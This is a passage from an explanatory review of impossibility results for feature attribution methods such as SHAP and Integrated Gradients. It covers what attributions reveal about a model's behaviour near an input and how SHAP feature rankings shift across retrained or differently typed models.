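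It also sets a demanding standard, because an explanation must rule out functions with certainty. A function counts as possible even if training would almost never produce it. Trained networks may be much better behaved than the theorem assumes, in which case a gradient could be good evidence without being proof. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data. They are concerned about high-risk decisions, where people expect explanations to be reliable.

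### SHAP on decision trees

Günther and colleagues prove that the SHAP scores for an input carry no information about other inputs if the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP evaluates the model far from that input.

The proof is for marginal SHAP, which mixes the feature values of the input x with values from the dataset. The scores therefore depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with x. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares a value with x. A deep tree can then give each of the user's other inputs any output without changing the SHAP scores at x, by putting each one in its own tiny box and adjusting the output somewhere else to keep the average the same.

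SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has at most K levels. Such a tree has at most 2^K leaves, each with a single output. The SHAP scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, so the user can work out the average from the scores and f(x). Fitting enough different outputs uses up all the leaves, leaving none that could be used to adjust the average. SHAP therefore rules out some combinations of outputs that the prediction alone would allow.

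The negative result also holds for additive models whose components are deep trees. On such a model, SHAP and occlusion give the same attributions if they use the same replacement values, and both are correct. The user still learns nothing about other inputs, because a tiny change in a feature's value can change its effect to any other value.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's attribution score reveals how the output responds to a small change in that feature. A loan applicant, for instance, might want to know whether raising their credit score would help.

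Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy both the completeness property described earlier and a property they call linearity, which means that each feature in an additive model gets the score it would get if its component were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For such methods, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, provided the class of models is rich enough, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks is.

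With one feature, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The functions x and 3x − 2x² are both 0 at a baseline of 0 and both 1 at the input 1, so both get a score of 1. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −1, so a user who expected a small increase in x to raise the output because the score is positive would be wrong about the second function. No rule based on the score alone can tell the two functions apart, so in the worst case such a rule predicts the direction of the change no better than guessing.

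A strict enough limit on curvature ensures that a feature's average slope along the Integrated Gradients path has the same sign as its slope at the input, but a limit on steepness does not. The average slope is the feature's Integrated Gradients score divided by its distance from the baseline. If the curvature is at most β and the path has length ℓ, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most βℓ/2. The two therefore have the same sign whenever the average slope is larger than βℓ/2 in size.

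In the example, the average slope is 1, so any β below 2 would be enough, but the function 3x − 2x² has a curvature of 4. The condition is much harder to meet for images. With an all-black baseline, the path to a typical MNIST image is about 9 units long, so a pixel's average slope would have to exceed 4.5β.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, which seems to contradict the theorem on gradients. For any one function, a small enough step exists, but its size depends on the function. Their formal result uses one step size for a whole class of functions, which is too strong without a limit on curvature, because for any step size, some function is flat at the input and rises sharply within that step.

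Even simple functions can lead to wrong conclusions. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at the input 1, with a baseline distribution in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.5. The score is 0.5a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2. If a follows a standard normal distribution, this happens 29% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attribution scores predicted which way the output would change, and whether they identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.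 Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which would fit the theory, but they did not measure curvature.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it on the model directly. A user with access to the network can find out what a particular change would do by making it and running the network again.

### Equally accurate models

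An attribution that is stable and informative for one network can still change when someone retrains the network. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are almost equal throughout a dataset. Then 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2 make almost the same predictions, and training could produce either. Each function has a constant gradient, so its attributions are stable, and a user who knows that the function is linear can reconstruct it from them. But the attributions for the two functions rank the features in opposite orders.

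Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a short theorem. If two equally good models put a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can do all of the following:

- match each model's own scores;
- stay the same for both models;
- put every pair of features in order.

A ranking that puts the same feature of the pair first for both models contradicts one of the models.

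They also measured how often the order changes in practice. They trained 20 neural networks with different random seeds on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. For 87% of the feature pairs, the order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons between two networks. Sampling noise explains little of this, since only 11% of pairs flipped that often when they kept one network and redrew SHAP's background samples.

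The 87% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of retraining, because each network was also tested on a different part of the data. In a similar experiment with tree-based models, using the same test set for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. The figures also describe rankings over a whole test set, not attributions for single predictions.

Correlation between features does not always cause flips. On data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although one pair of features had a correlation of 0.86. One feature in that pair was much more important than the other, so retraining did not change their order.

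One proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which gives similar features similar scores. For the two linear functions above, averaging the slopes gives (2, 2). This average hardly changes with retraining, but it describes neither function. Raising x1 alone by one unit raises the output by 3 in one function and by 1 in the other, and someone affected by a decision needs to know which function produced it.

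Changing the type of model can also change the attribution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP rankings from five models on 24 tabular datasets, using only inputs for which all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. In one example, two models rated the same defendants as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for logistic regression.

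A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.51 |
| Linear and neural network | 0.51 |

The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. This explanation fits the linear and tree-based models, but the two neural networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with models of other types. Some of the disagreement may come from different outputs, since two models can predict the same class with different probabilities.

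*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also reports a perfect correlation between XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical rankings for every seed unless it randomly samples rows or features. The paper therefore probably compared a model with an exact copy of itself, which would not show that retraining is harmless.

Standard linear models usually have a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so retraining with a new random seed gives the same weights. A neural network with low curvature around its inputs may not have a single best set, and different seeds can still give it different slopes. The high agreement between linear models therefore does not mean that training a neural network to be more linear would make its attributions consistent across retraining.
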